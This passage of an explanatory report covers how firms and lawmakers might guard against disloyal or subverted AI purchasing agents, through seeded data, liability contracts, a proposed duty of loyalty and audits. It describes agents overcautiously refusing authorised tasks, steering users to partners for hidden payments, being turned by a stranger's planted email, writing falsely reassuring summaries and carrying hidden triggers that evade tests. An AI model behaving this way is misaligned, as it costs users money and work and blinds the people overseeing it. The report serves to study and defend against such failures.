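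A firm can trace a leak among several recipients by varying a few details between the copies it sends. Three details with two versions each give eight combinations, so the firm can send a different combination to each of eight suppliers. A rival that obtains two copies can compare them and remove the details that differ.

Like the planted credentials, a seed exposes a leak only if somebody uses it where the firm can see. A rival that read the mail only to decide when to act would go undetected. The firm also can't use seeds to detect bad advice, or to tell whether a leak came from a disloyal agent or from a loyal one that discloses too much. Seeds can also mislead the firm's own agent. If the pump maker plants a fictitious quotation of $7.60, ordinary software has to remove it before the agent compares prices.

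### Who pays when an agent is subverted

Suppose a stranger's email makes the purchasing agent order 1,000 bearings the firm doesn't need. An honest supplier delivers them, and the stranger has disappeared. The supplier relied on a valid order, the firm never wanted the bearings, and the company that provides the agent had warned that its output might be wrong.

American law is unclear about who should bear the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, finds that existing rules on unauthorised transactions and consumer payments offer only partial analogies, so contracts matter a great deal. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and found that all four put the risk of relying on the product's output largely on the user.

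A business may be able to negotiate, and Davis Wright Tremaine recommends that contracts with agent suppliers cover security, logging, incident notification and liability. If the supplier has to pay a penalty *F* when the firm detects and proves a betrayal, the rule for stakes changes so that *p* multiplies the sum of *F* and the lost future profit. With a one-in-four chance of detection and a $5,000 penalty, the largest gain that wouldn't tempt the supplier rises from $112.50 to about $1,360, and the cap on orders from $2,250 to about $27,000. Good logs help the firm prove a betrayal, which it must do to collect the penalty.

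### A duty of loyalty for suppliers

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of an agent with a conflict of interest, whose user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, but the user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

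Genasci Smith and colleagues explain why agency law doesn't already solve this. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so the software can't owe the duty. Its developer probably doesn't owe it either, because an agency relationship requires the user to have direct control over the agent's actions. They want Congress to impose the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting in fields such as health care and finance. These companies would have to:

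- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners against the users' interests;
- get informed consent before using data for anything except the user's instructions;
- get the user's agreement before certain high-stakes actions.

A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026 has similar aims. The discussion draft he published in June, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would forbid an agent from benefiting at its user's expense, or from passing its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific consent. Users could see records of the agent's actions, and no contract could waive these duties.

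The bill would do little for the pump maker, because it deals with consumers' agents on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers. It also fits cases where a company takes hidden commissions, which clearly violates a duty of loyalty, better than cases where an outsider turns the agent with a planted email. In the second case the company has been careless at worst, and the bill doesn't specify who bears the loss. The bill attributes violations to the provider when they form "a pattern or practice". A single betrayal after years of good service, as in the student's story, might not qualify unless the provider had failed to take reasonable precautions.

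Enforcement is also difficult, because a user who overpays by $25 probably won't notice and certainly won't sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. The draft bill would count each affected user as a separate violation when the commission sets a fine, so small overcharges to many people could bring a large fine.

The Loyal Agents initiative tries to build loyalty into products without waiting for a statute. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes it as a collaboration with Consumer Reports. In Greenwood's report for the initiative, the provider accepts specific duties by contract, such as disclosing any seller's payment that influences a recommendation, and software tests whether the agent keeps to them. Greenwood argues that such promises are commercially feasible, since companies that sell software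 to law firms already accept limited duties of this kind to protect lawyers' confidential communications.

Greenwood tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini under such a contract in 47 scenarios. A language model judged the agent loyal in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. Notable failures included excessive caution, where the agent refused tasks that the user had authorised. The test provides little evidence about conflicts of interest, because only three scenarios included the check for hidden payments. Nobody had tried to corrupt the tested model, either. A planted agent could pass all 47 scenarios if none of them contained its trigger, so the contract protects the user mainly by making the provider liable afterwards.

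### Cost, usefulness and tired reviewers

Every safeguard takes time or money, and Tomašev and colleagues recognise that checking a short, routine, low-risk task may take more of either than the task is worth. The pump maker can match its spending on checks to the stakes. Suppose a second opinion costs $20 and would expose any lie, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the first adviser is lying. The second opinion then saves an average of $20 on an $8,000 order, which only covers its fee, and $1,000 on the $400,000 contract.

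A more serious objection is that a tightly limited agent isn't much use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that revoking permissions after every task is awkward for recurring work, which is a main reason to have an agent. Meta expects its rule to fit badly with some valuable uses, such as background processes. How much usefulness a firm loses depends on how its spending is spread across decisions. If the pump maker places an $8,000 order in nineteen weeks out of twenty and decides on a $400,000 contract in the other, it can leave the small orders to the agent, which then makes 95 per cent of the decisions but controls only 28 per cent of the spending. A firm whose decisions are all large would save much less work.

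People may also start to approve requests without checking them, and Genasci Smith and colleagues oppose requiring approval for everything because that would defeat the purpose of having an agent. It is better to ask rarely and provide better evidence. A buyer who spends ten seconds on each of 100 approvals uses about 17 minutes, roughly enough time to examine two important orders for eight minutes each. The buyer should see the order as the supplier received it, along with the competing quotations, because a subverted agent can write a falsely reassuring summary.

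The firm can also measure how attentive its reviewers are. Over a few months, it could slip 20 test orders into the approval queue, each overpriced by 5 per cent, and cancel any that the buyer approves. If the buyer catches 12, the chance of detection is about 60 per cent. Without a penalty clause, the firm should then cap the week's orders at about $5,400.
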